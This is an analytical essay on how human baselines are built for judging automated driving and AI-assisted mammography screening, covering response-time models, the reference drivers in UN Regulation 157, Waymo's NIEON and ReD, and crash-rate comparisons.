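A response time depends on when timing starts, and researchers have used several starting points. Green's website, Visual Expert, distinguishes between timing from when an object becomes visible and timing from when the driver perceives it. The second is difficult to measure. In one study the site describes, drivers had to return to the scene and point out where they had first seen an obstacle, but by then they expected it to be there.

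Suppose a driver approaching a stopped car at 30 m/s starts braking 60 m away. If the clock starts when the car comes into view at 300 m, the response time is 8 seconds. If it starts at 134 m, where looming (the growth of the car's visual angle) reaches the conventional detection threshold, the response time is 2.5 seconds. If it starts when the visual angle is growing at 0.02 radians per second, the driver braked about 0.3 seconds before the clock started.

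Engström and colleagues at Waymo, which develops automated driving systems, proposed measuring response time from the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectations. Drivers expect to see brake lights at a red traffic light but not on an empty motorway. At a junction, a driver may be surprised by something that doesn't happen, as when a car that should give way keeps going at the same speed until it can no longer stop comfortably.

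The choice of when to start timing a response matters most when a situation begins normally. Suppose a car slows to leave a main road, and the driver behind deliberately closes the gap, expecting it to complete the turn. The car stops unexpectedly 2.5 seconds after its brake lights come on, and the driver behind brakes 1.2 seconds after that. The response time is 1.2 seconds if measured from the unexpected stop, but 3.7 seconds if measured from the brake lights, which looks like inattention.

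In the surprise-based account, a driver starts with a belief about what will happen and revises it as contrary evidence arrives. Once the new belief is strong enough, the driver brakes or steers. Stronger evidence produces a faster response, much as in the accumulator model of looming.

To turn this into a number, Engström and colleagues had people study recordings and mark two moments. The first was the earliest surprising evidence. The second was the point at which the danger should have been certain, which for rear-end conflicts they set at a growth rate of 0.05 radians per second. They called that value "somewhat arbitrary". The interval between the two moments is the ramp-up time. A straight line fitted to 36 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 gave:

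response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The formula predicts a response after 0.63 seconds if the evidence arrives all at once, and after 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to build up. These times include moving the foot to the brake and the delay before the car slows.

Engström and colleagues then applied the formula to the four simulator studies that Markkula and colleagues had used. Timing started when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead came on unexpectedly.

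| Time gap at start | Speed of driver and vehicle ahead | Braking of vehicle ahead | Average response time | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 80 and 48 km/h | 0.60 g | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 80 and 80 km/h | 0.35 g | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 1.5 s | 70 and 80 km/h | 0.51 g | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.5 s | 90 and 90 km/h | 0.55 g | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The longest average response time is three times the shortest, although every driver was looking at a vehicle that braked without warning. The formula reproduces the broad pattern, but its prediction for the last study is 0.8 seconds too short. Four averages make for a small test, and both groups used the same four, so their successes are not independent. Among the 36 real conflicts, the correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explained only about 30% of the variation.

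Even so, using a fixed human response time can reverse a comparison with a machine. An automated system that responds in one second when the danger appears all at once is faster than Green's 1.25 seconds but slower than the 0.63 seconds that the formula predicts. In the last simulator scenario, a system that responded in two seconds would be slower than the fixed figure but faster than the people tested. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* makes the same general criticism of fixed times, which also appear in the driver models of UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping.

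The formula describes a select group of drivers. Engström and colleagues examined 60 events and removed 14 in which the driver had looked away, five in which the driver did not respond, and one in which the driver was drowsy. They wanted a baseline of unimpaired drivers with their eyes on the conflict, and Waymo acknowledges that no driver is always like this. The baseline therefore leaves out fatigue and distraction, two of the main differences between a test and an ordinary journey, even though the data came from real roads.

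Deciding what counts as surprising also takes judgement, and people marking a recording of a near-crash know that something is about to go wrong. Engström and colleagues outlined an automated version in which a model trained on driving data predicts where another vehicle will be a second later. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so an outcome with a probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. An accumulator adds up the surprise until the total reaches the level for braking or steering. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops these measures further for use in testing and inside automated vehicles. Automating the judgement makes the starting point precise, but the human baseline then depends on how closely the model's predictions match a driver's expectations.

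### Reading mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiologists who read screening mammograms (breast X-rays) rarely have a cancer to find. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, while a typical laboratory search task has a target in half of its trials.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared nine experienced radiologists' decisions in the laboratory and in the clinic about whether to recall women for further tests. In the laboratory, each radiologist reread mammograms that they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of the nine had seen there. Both sets contained more abnormal cases than ordinary screening would. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and they also differed less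 from one another there (P < 0.01). A laboratory baseline would have made these radiologists look worse, and less alike in performance, than they were in the clinic.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a difference in the other direction. Over nine months they added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 screening radiologists. Each case went to one radiologist, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of all cases. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

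| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

An AI system that found 80% of these cancers would do better than people did in the clinic but worse than people did in the laboratory, if its false alarms were comparable.

The rarity of targets alone can produce a difference this large. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one they are unsure about.

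Greater willingness to report probably doesn't explain the whole improvement that Evans and colleagues found. In a standard model of detection, a reader who went from finding 70% of cancers to finding 88% only by reporting more doubtful cases would also raise their false alarm rate from 20% to about 42%. The actual rate was 27%, although this is a rough estimate based on 50 healthy cases. The radiologists may also have looked more carefully in the laboratory. Higher stakes are an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists missed more cancers when they believed real patients depended on them.

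Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, asked ten expert readers in Australia to reread cases from their own clinical work with the same information they had in the clinic. Agreement between clinic and test was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as high as the 0.77 for readers who took the same test twice. Performance tended to be better in the test, possibly because readers found more cancers. Gur and colleagues found the opposite, but Soh and colleagues pointed out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic, which may explain the difference.

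Soh and colleagues' choice of cases may have contributed to that improvement. Their intended test sets contained ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed. This fixed the clinical detection rate at about 50%, probably well below the readers' usual rate, so the rate on a second reading was likely to be higher even if the test setting had no effect.

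Location alone may have little effect on test performance. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference overall, though both groups knew they were taking a test.

Performance also changes during a working session. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million screen readings in Norway and found that both correct and false alarms became less common later in a batch. Readers may miss more as they tire, but they may also become more selective after seeing the earlier images. A short test would capture little of either effect.

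### Control and realism

Field data are noisy and confounded, which is a reason to prefer laboratory baselines. Nobody assigns drivers to emergencies at random, so the people who meet a sudden hazard may differ from those who meet a gradual one. Markkula and colleagues had to estimate distances from video, and some of their vehicles recorded speed only once a second. Evans and colleagues changed the setting and the frequency of cancer at the same time. They had little choice, since radiologists would have noticed immediately if half the patients in a clinic had cancer, and keeping cancer rare in the laboratory would have meant reading thousands of healthy cases.

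Laboratories are useful for finding out what causes a difference in performance because researchers can control the conditions. In the search experiment, they could attribute the extra misses to rarity because they varied how often the target appeared. But control doesn't make a result representative. A response time measured precisely in forewarned drivers may not apply to drivers who have had no warning. Researchers need to know what people can do under good conditions to judge whether an attentive person could have avoided a crash. If they want to know whether replacing human drivers would prevent crashes, they need to know how people actually drive, including when they are tired or looking at a phone.

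### Trials in working screening programmes

A randomised trial in a working clinic can combine control with realistic conditions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. One group had standard double reading without AI. In the other, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and to help them detect cancers.

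| Outcome | Standard double reading | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A study in which radiologists reread old images can include known interval cancers, but it can't show whether a new way of screening leads to fewer of them or how radiologists behave when AI changes their daily work. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) notes that earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in reading workload.

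The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, the limit set in advance, but is compatible with no difference. Based on the published rates, AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the remaining 65 or so would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

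Radiologists worked in both groups, so the trial did not compare AI alone with people. The 73.8% is a human baseline for double reading under real conditions, and the 80.5% is the result for radiologists working with AI. EDITH, a larger British trial of AI-assisted screening, had begun recruiting by December 2026 and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and last three years.

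## Reference drivers built from models

Researchers would ideally compare an automated driving system with human drivers by putting both through the same emergency many times. They cannot do this on public roads, and it is hard even in a simulator, because a participant who has met one sudden hazard expects the next. Regulators and companies therefore use a reference driver, a mathematical model of a human driver that takes the automated system's place in a simulated emergency, so that researchers can compare the two outcomes. Earlier runs do not affect how the model responds. According to Waymo (2022), simulation also lets the company test new software in thousands of scenarios within hours, which would take months or years on a track or road.

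The drawback is that the human baseline becomes software, with delays and braking limits that somebody had to choose. Those choices can determine which crashes count as ones a human would have avoided.

### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on a motorway. It classes an emergency as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver could have avoided the collision. The system must avoid a collision in preventable emergencies, while in unpreventable ones it can only make the collision less severe. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) offers two models of this driver as guidance. They cover three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

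The first model can brake but not steer. When a car in the next lane cuts in, it works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, since drivers normally wander that far.
2. It then waits 0.4 seconds, which represents perceiving the risk, and another 0.75 seconds, which represents starting to brake.
3. It brakes if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. The deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

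Suppose an automated car is closing at 10 m/s on a car that cuts in and then holds its speed. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m during the 1.15-second delay, 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and 3.9 m more before the speeds match. The first model therefore needs a gap of about 21 m to avoid a collision, measured from the moment the other car strays too far from its lane centre. A driver who responds half a second sooner needs about 16 m.

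If the gap is 18 m at that moment, the quicker driver avoids the other car and the model hits it at a closing speed of about 6.7 m/s. If the model is the baseline, this crash counts as unpreventable and an automated system that has the same crash can still meet the standard, but the system fails if the quicker driver is the baseline. The effect grows with speed, because in half a second the gap shrinks by 5 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s and by 10 m at 20 m/s.

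The second model uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. It assumes that the other car might brake to a stop at 7 m/s² and calculates two gaps. At the safe gap, the automated car could stop in time with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², while at the unsafe gap it would need the model's maximum of 6 m/s². Both calculations allow 0.75 seconds for reacting. The risk rises from 0 at the safe gap to 1 at the unsafe gap, and the model multiplies it by 4 m/s² to get the braking. The model brakes harder, up to 6 m/s², only when comfortable braking would no longer prevent a collision if the other car kept its present speed.

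In one example, an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s and a car in the next lane at 20 m/s. The safe gap is about 72 m and the unsafe gap about 44 m. At 58 m, halfway between them, the risk is 0.5 and the model brakes at about 2 m/s², although the time to collision is still 11.6 seconds. The first model would not brake until the gap shrank to 10 m.

The second model brakes only if the other car, at its current sideways speed, would close the sideways gap before the automated car had passed it. At these speeds, passing takes more than 13 seconds for cars 4.5 m long. If the cars are 1.7 m apart sideways, a drift of 13 cm per second towards the automated car is enough to start the braking.

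*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the reasoning behind this design. The regulation's models at the time either did nothing or braked fully, whereas defensive drivers slow gently before an emergency develops. In the centre's simulations, anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios, and the fuzzy model classified real traffic best of the four models. The centre proposed adding it to the regulation to set a higher safety standard.

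### The regulation's models in real near-crashes

Everyday traffic contains few emergencies, so a model can do well there and still fail in an emergency. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2, the American study of everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video, removed the driver's braking, and let each model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

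| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Timing compared with the human driver | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In all three of the first model's crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model uses only that car's position in its lane, and it reacts after the same delay whether the car drifts over or swerves. People seem to have used more information, since 63% started braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane.

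The second model had the opposite weakness and sometimes braked too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argued that a competent driver would not brake for every small sideways movement. Braking early can also make the test too strict. Suppose a car drifts slightly, straightens up, and two seconds later swerves across. A model that slowed at the drift may avoid a collision that even a careful person could not, and the crash would then count as preventable under the regulation.

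The selection of events could have biased this test in either direction. Every event was a near-crash, so all the human drivers had avoided a collision. That probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The researchers also excluded drivers who steered away, since neither model can steer, and events in which distraction had contributed. On the other hand, SHRP 2 found near-crashes mainly through harsh braking, so drivers who slowed early are again missing. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers.

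Olleja and colleagues thought their sample was closer to average drivers, or even worse ones, than to careful and competent ones. If so, the result counts more heavily against the first model, which should have braked earlier than these drivers but usually braked later. It counts less against the second, because careful drivers might also have responded somewhat earlier than this sample. How much earlier is unknown, since nobody has measured how careful and competent drivers respond in the same events.

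### Waymo's NIEON model

Waymo built its own reference driver, a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). A conflict is a situation that requires urgent braking or steering. NIEON represents a driver who is never drunk or sleepy and always watches the road ahead.

NIEON's response time comes from the surprise-based framework of Engström and colleagues, which Waymo extended from rear-end conflicts to other kinds of conflict. For each kind, Waymo defined what a driver expects at first and what counts as surprising. Once NIEON responds, its deceleration reaches 8.3 m/s² in less than 0.3 seconds. It can also brake and swerve left or right, within limits on sideways acceleration taken from human near-crashes.

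In the earlier cut-in example, NIEON would need about 14 m, a third less than the 21 m for the regulation's first model, even though both models represent an attentive human. This estimate assumes that the surprise comes all at once, when the other car strays too far, and that the 0.63-second response time for sudden rear-end conflicts also applies to a cut-in.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared NIEON with Waymo's system in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They started with all 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017 and dropped those that lacked records or fell outside the system's operating conditions, which left 72. In these crashes, they could replace 91 road users with the Waymo system. Fifty-two of those road users had made the surprising move that led to the crash, such as running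 a red light, and the Waymo system never made that move. The other 39 had been responding to somebody else's move. In their place, the Waymo system avoided 20 crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, and in three another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 became conflicts, and NIEON took over only in those.

| In the 16 conflicts | Waymo system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
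| Reduction in serious injury risk from the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

The Waymo system was therefore superhuman relative to NIEON in these simulations, but by only two collisions. If the two were equally good and their outcomes differed in two scenarios, Waymo would do better in both a quarter of the time. The injury results favour Waymo more consistently, with a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six of NIEON's collisions, mainly because the Waymo system responded earlier. All six involved a vehicle turning left across NIEON's path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before impact.

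The 2026 paper repeats figures that Waymo released in 2022, so they describe software from that year or earlier. Waymo has since used NIEON more widely. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes it as part of the acceptance criterion for the driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo reported that its system's performance was collectively "comparable or better" than NIEON's across the scenarios in that testing programme, but NIEON may still have done better in some of them.

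### ReD and active inference

NIEON has a response time and a small set of manoeuvres, but it doesn't revise its plan as the situation changes. In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (short for Reference Driver), which does revise its plan. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying model, which researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology developed.

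Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so that what they observe matches what they expect and prefer. In the driver model, each possible plan has a score called expected free energy. A plan scores low, which is good, if it is likely to keep the car at its desired speed, in its lane, under gentle control and clear of collisions. A plan that would yield useful information also scores lower. The model repeats four steps:

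1. **Perception.** The model receives the other car's visual angle and looming, not its exact distance and speed. Looming below a fixed threshold has no effect.
2. **Prediction.** It generates many possible paths for the other car and favours those that obey traffic rules. Once the other car breaks a rule, this preference weakens.
3. **Surprise.** It adds up how badly the current plan is likely to turn out. When the total reaches a set level, it looks for a new plan.
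4. **Choice.** It compares a limited number of plans that involve braking, steering or both, and takes the one with the lowest score. Moving from accelerator to brake takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, the modelled driver followed another car at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. After the car ahead braked, perception took 0.6 seconds, the build-up of surprise another 0.6 and the pedal change 0.2. The total response time of 1.4 seconds therefore resulted from the situation rather than being set in advance. With a shorter gap, perception took only about 0.2 seconds. The model still assumes a fixed looming threshold, which Markkula and colleagues rejected in their laboratory experiment, although the build-up of surprise that follows makes the total delay vary.

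Unlike NIEON, ReD needs nobody to mark when a surprise begins and ends, so it can run on large sets of scenarios automatically.

### Checking the model against people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three kinds of emergency. In the first, a car ahead braked suddenly. Across 896 simulations, the model was slower to brake when the initial gap was larger, in line with a published analysis of many human experiments. It also braked harder when there was less time left, as people do.

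The second comparison used a driving simulator study at the University of Leeds, *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025). An oncoming car suddenly steered towards the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle, with the same time to collision at each angle. Most participants avoided a crash at the steep angle by steering towards the opposite lane, and at the shallow angle by steering towards the edge of the road, but most crashed at the medium angle.

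Johnson and colleagues suggested that the medium incursion left people unsure where the other car would go, so they saw no clear way out until it was too late. They typically responded 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the incursion began. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) also describes drivers waiting before they respond, and criticises general reaction-time assumptions that ignore this. Waiting can be sensible, because the oncoming car may return to its lane and an early swerve could then cause the collision. A reference driver with a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds would be a poor model of how people respond in this situation.

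The active-inference model reproduced the pattern, colliding in 82% of medium incursions and 6% of shallow ones. It matched the timing of people's steering less well, typically steering at least half a second later than they did in shallow incursions.

Agreement in these two emergencies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit them. They kept the settings unchanged for the third comparison, which made it a fairer test. It used data from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, in which a car on a side road turned right into the participant's lane without giving way. The data included 26 human responses for each of two versions. People and the model both avoided most collisions when the other car started from a standstill, and both often crashed when it came through without stopping. The model's median response times were generally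 within 0.2 seconds of the human medians.

The researchers then removed parts of the model one at a time. When they removed the randomness from its predictions of the other car's path, it avoided every collision in the Leeds and Guelph emergencies. When they let it consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate in the medium incursion fell from 82% to 52%. Both changes made the simulated driver safer in these tests but a worse model of people. An automated system that crashed in 60% of medium incursions would be rated better than human against the original model but worse than human against the version that considers more plans.

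This makes it harder to justify Waymo's description of ReD as a "careful and competent" driver. The comparisons are good evidence that the model behaves like people in these situations, including in its collisions, but they don't show that those people were careful enough.

The evidence is also limited to encounters with one other vehicle, which did not react to the driver, and the researchers specified the relevant traffic rules separately for each emergency. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly says that rule-based reference drivers can handle only one to three road users, and proposes a model that learns from a large set of human driving data. Such a model could cover busier scenes, but Schumann and colleagues point out that such data contain few emergencies. A learned driver might therefore be least realistic in emergencies, where a safety test most needs it to be realistic.

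### Who builds the baseline

Waymo designed NIEON, built the system it compared with NIEON, and ran the simulations. It also employs four of the seven people who wrote the active-inference paper. A developer in this position could make its product look good by giving the reference driver slow responses or weak brakes.

Some of the published details are reassuring. NIEON brakes harder than the regulation's first model and reaches full braking in about half the time. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the Chandler crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for. However, Scanlon and colleagues say their paper is not a full technical description of NIEON. The response times for left-turn conflicts came from Waymo's own library of scenario definitions and additional driving data. Since Waymo's advantage came mainly from responding earlier, an outsider would most need to check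 those response times.

ReD is easier to check because Waymo has released research code for the active-inference model. The code has a non-commercial licence that allows its use for benchmarking in research publications, so outside researchers can change the settings and see whether a result still holds.

The near-crash results for Regulation 157 show that a regulator's model is not necessarily better. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use different approaches to the careful and competent driver, without presuming any of them to be better, and ask manufacturers to explain theirs. The value of such a rule would depend largely on whether the authority can test the explanation. One practical check would be to run several reference drivers on the same scenarios, since a system that beats them all has a much stronger claim than one that beats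 only its developer's own model.

### What happens before the conflict

NIEON drives the same way as the automated system until the conflict starts, with the same speed and position. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to isolate how well each driver responds once the conflict begins. If the two had arrived at different speeds, the result would also have depended on how they drove beforehand.

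But the method can hide bad driving. Suppose an automated system passes a row of parked cars at 15 m/s where a careful person would slow to 10 m/s. A child steps out, and the system and NIEON both hit the child because they were travelling at 15 m/s. The test records a tie, although a careful person driving at 10 m/s might have stopped.

One of the Chandler crashes shows a mild form of this effect. The original driver was driving just below the speed limit when a car turned left across the road. NIEON was given the Waymo system's speed, which was at the limit, and could not slow down before impact. Although NIEON is always attentive, its injury risk was slightly higher than that of the human in the real crash.

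The reference driver can also benefit from what it inherits. When the Waymo system slows early for a risky junction, NIEON starts from that lower speed too. The comparison of 12 with 10 leaves out the 20 crashes that the Waymo system avoided without an urgent manoeuvre, although avoiding them may be the system's more important achievement. The result therefore cannot show whether the whole trip would have been safer with an attentive human at the wheel.

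Waymo says that ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. If it can, that would address the problem. But the three comparisons with human data all concerned responses after another vehicle had created a conflict, so they do not show how closely ReD matches human driving before a conflict arises.

### Which emergencies get into the test

A comparison on fatal human crashes covers situations in which at least one person failed badly, and leaves out those that people handle easily but a machine might not. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, made this argument in *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022). He approved of NIEON as an ideal upper bound on human performance, partly because it avoids arguments about whether to compare the machine with a tired 16-year-old or a rested professional. But he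 called the result "only half the story", because a safe automated vehicle must also avoid mistakes that people would rarely make, such as responding wrongly to traffic cones at roadworks.

The Chandler set also excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph, motorway slip roads and vehicles towing something. Waymo's later testing programme draws on a much broader collection, which includes human crash data, the company's own driving and situations its experts think likely. Staff also alter recorded encounters to make them more dangerous, for example by changing another vehicle's speed. Kusano and colleagues argue that this collection converges on a representative set for a given area as the company adds situations its vehicles encounter on the road.

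That is a reasonable answer for emergencies that other road users cause, which is all the programme is meant to cover, but it does not address Koopman's point about the machine's own unusual mistakes. A collection can only include situations that somebody has met or imagined, and a reference driver is little help when the danger comes from a misunderstanding that no human would have. Waymo describes the programme as one of many methods it uses to decide whether its vehicles are ready. Evidence about unexpected failures has to come largely from the other methods, including records from real roads.

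### Above or below real drivers

The trade publication IoT World Today called NIEON "superhuman" in a headline, *Waymo Tests AVs Against 'Superhuman' Driver* (2022). NIEON's attention never lapses, which is true of no real person. Its reactions are not exceptional, because Waymo fitted them to people who were watching the road. The model uses a single estimate for each situation, so some attentive drivers would respond sooner. NIEON may brake harder than the norm, since it reaches about 0.85 g, well over the 0.5 g that Green gives for most drivers. Waymo derived the higher figure from human crashes and near-crashes.

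The regulation's first model also brakes harder than Green would expect of most drivers, but in sudden cut-ins it starts braking later than ordinary people do. The second model is more cautious than the people in the near-crashes, and its maximum braking is gentler than the first model's. ReD is close to typical attentive participants in a simulator and, like them, has trouble choosing an escape route. The four can't be put in a single ranking from weak to strong, because each can do better than people in one part of the task and worse in another.

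A reference driver with typical reactions can be much safer than a typical driver. Suppose a person is attentive in nine conflicts out of ten and crashes in 5% of those, but is distracted in the tenth and crashes in half of such cases. This person crashes in 9.5% of conflicts overall. A model that always reacts as this person does when attentive crashes in only 5%. Scanlon and colleagues likewise distinguish a driver who always responds at the average level from one who has an average crash rate. A system that only equals NIEON could therefore crash far less often than the driving population, provided that it gets into no more conflicts and makes no new kinds of mistake.

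## Crash rates and the average driver

A reference driver shows only how a conflict might have ended with a particular kind of human at the wheel. Crash records also reflect how often conflicts arise. Once an automated driving system has covered millions of miles, researchers can compare its crashes per mile with a human baseline, the crash rate of everyone who drives in the area, including drunk and distracted drivers.

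### Building a population baseline

Comparing the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers requires a crash count and a mileage for each, but these are recorded differently. Police record human drivers' crashes, and government agencies estimate how far people drive. A self-driving car company knows its own mileage, and until 2025 US rules required it to report even trivial collisions. Researchers therefore have to match the place, the type of road, the vehicles and the reporting rule.

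Comparisons can also go wrong when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the matching human figure. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles has a rate 24% lower than the human one, but its rate would look 32% higher if someone used 1.9 by mistake.

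Location and time matter just as much. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the 50 most populous US urban areas and found that the fatal crash rate was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. The table combines their figures with other common mismatches.

| Mismatch | Likely effect on the machine's result |
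|---|---|
| Crashes counted for humans, crashed vehicles for the machine | Looks worse, since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles |
| City fleet compared with the national rate of fatal crashes | Looks better, since large urban areas generally have lower rates than the country as a whole |
| Motorway miles included for humans only | Looks worse on fatal crashes, since surface streets have 2.3 times the motorway rate |
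| Fleet that works mostly at night compared with drivers at all hours | Looks worse, since weekend nights have 6.2 times the fatal risk of weekday daytimes |
| New fleet compared with cars of all ages | Looks better, since newer cars have fewer insurance claims |
| All contacts counted for the machine, only police-reported crashes for humans | Looks much worse |

Researchers can't correct all of these, because public data on human mileage rarely show the hour or the state of the driver.

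### The Insurance Institute study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by motor insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses crash reports that companies filed with the federal road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. It covers only Waymo because no other company published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

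After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents from all companies. They dropped about a quarter because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or the incident did not count as a crash (for example, a parking gate arm hit the car). Of the 736 incidents left, 372 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

The researchers then read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They aimed to ignore the expensive sensors, which a light knock can damage, and the company name on the side of the car. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, but generally not if somebody had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

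They answered "yes" for 25 of the 372 incidents, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. To be cautious, they counted the maybes as police-reportable, which gave 64 crashes, or 17% of the reports. Their human baseline was police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
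|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower for Waymo, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The mix of cities doesn't explain it either. Human drivers did a much larger share of their driving in Los Angeles than Waymo did, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage in that city gives an overall human rate of 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

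The results for single cities are less certain. With one fewer crash in Austin, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher. Because of random variation, the 25 crashes in San Francisco are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 58% below the human rate. The human figures for San Francisco also cover the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the city. If people crash more often per mile in the city than in its suburbs, the 35% figure understates how much lower Waymo's crash rate is.

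The Phoenix figure may instead be too high. Arizona's threshold for police-reported damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human count there probably includes more minor crashes. The mileage estimate is also doubtful. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of human crashes in Phoenix hardly changed, but the government's estimate of miles driven fell by 18%, which pushed the crash rate up by 22%. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in reporting, though their checks suggested that the problem made no substantive difference to the results.

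Waymo's lead over human drivers also varied by type of crash. Its cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below the human one, and were rear-ended 13 times, a rate 40% below. Its rate was 85% lower for single-vehicle crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but there were only three of them.

### Counting every contact

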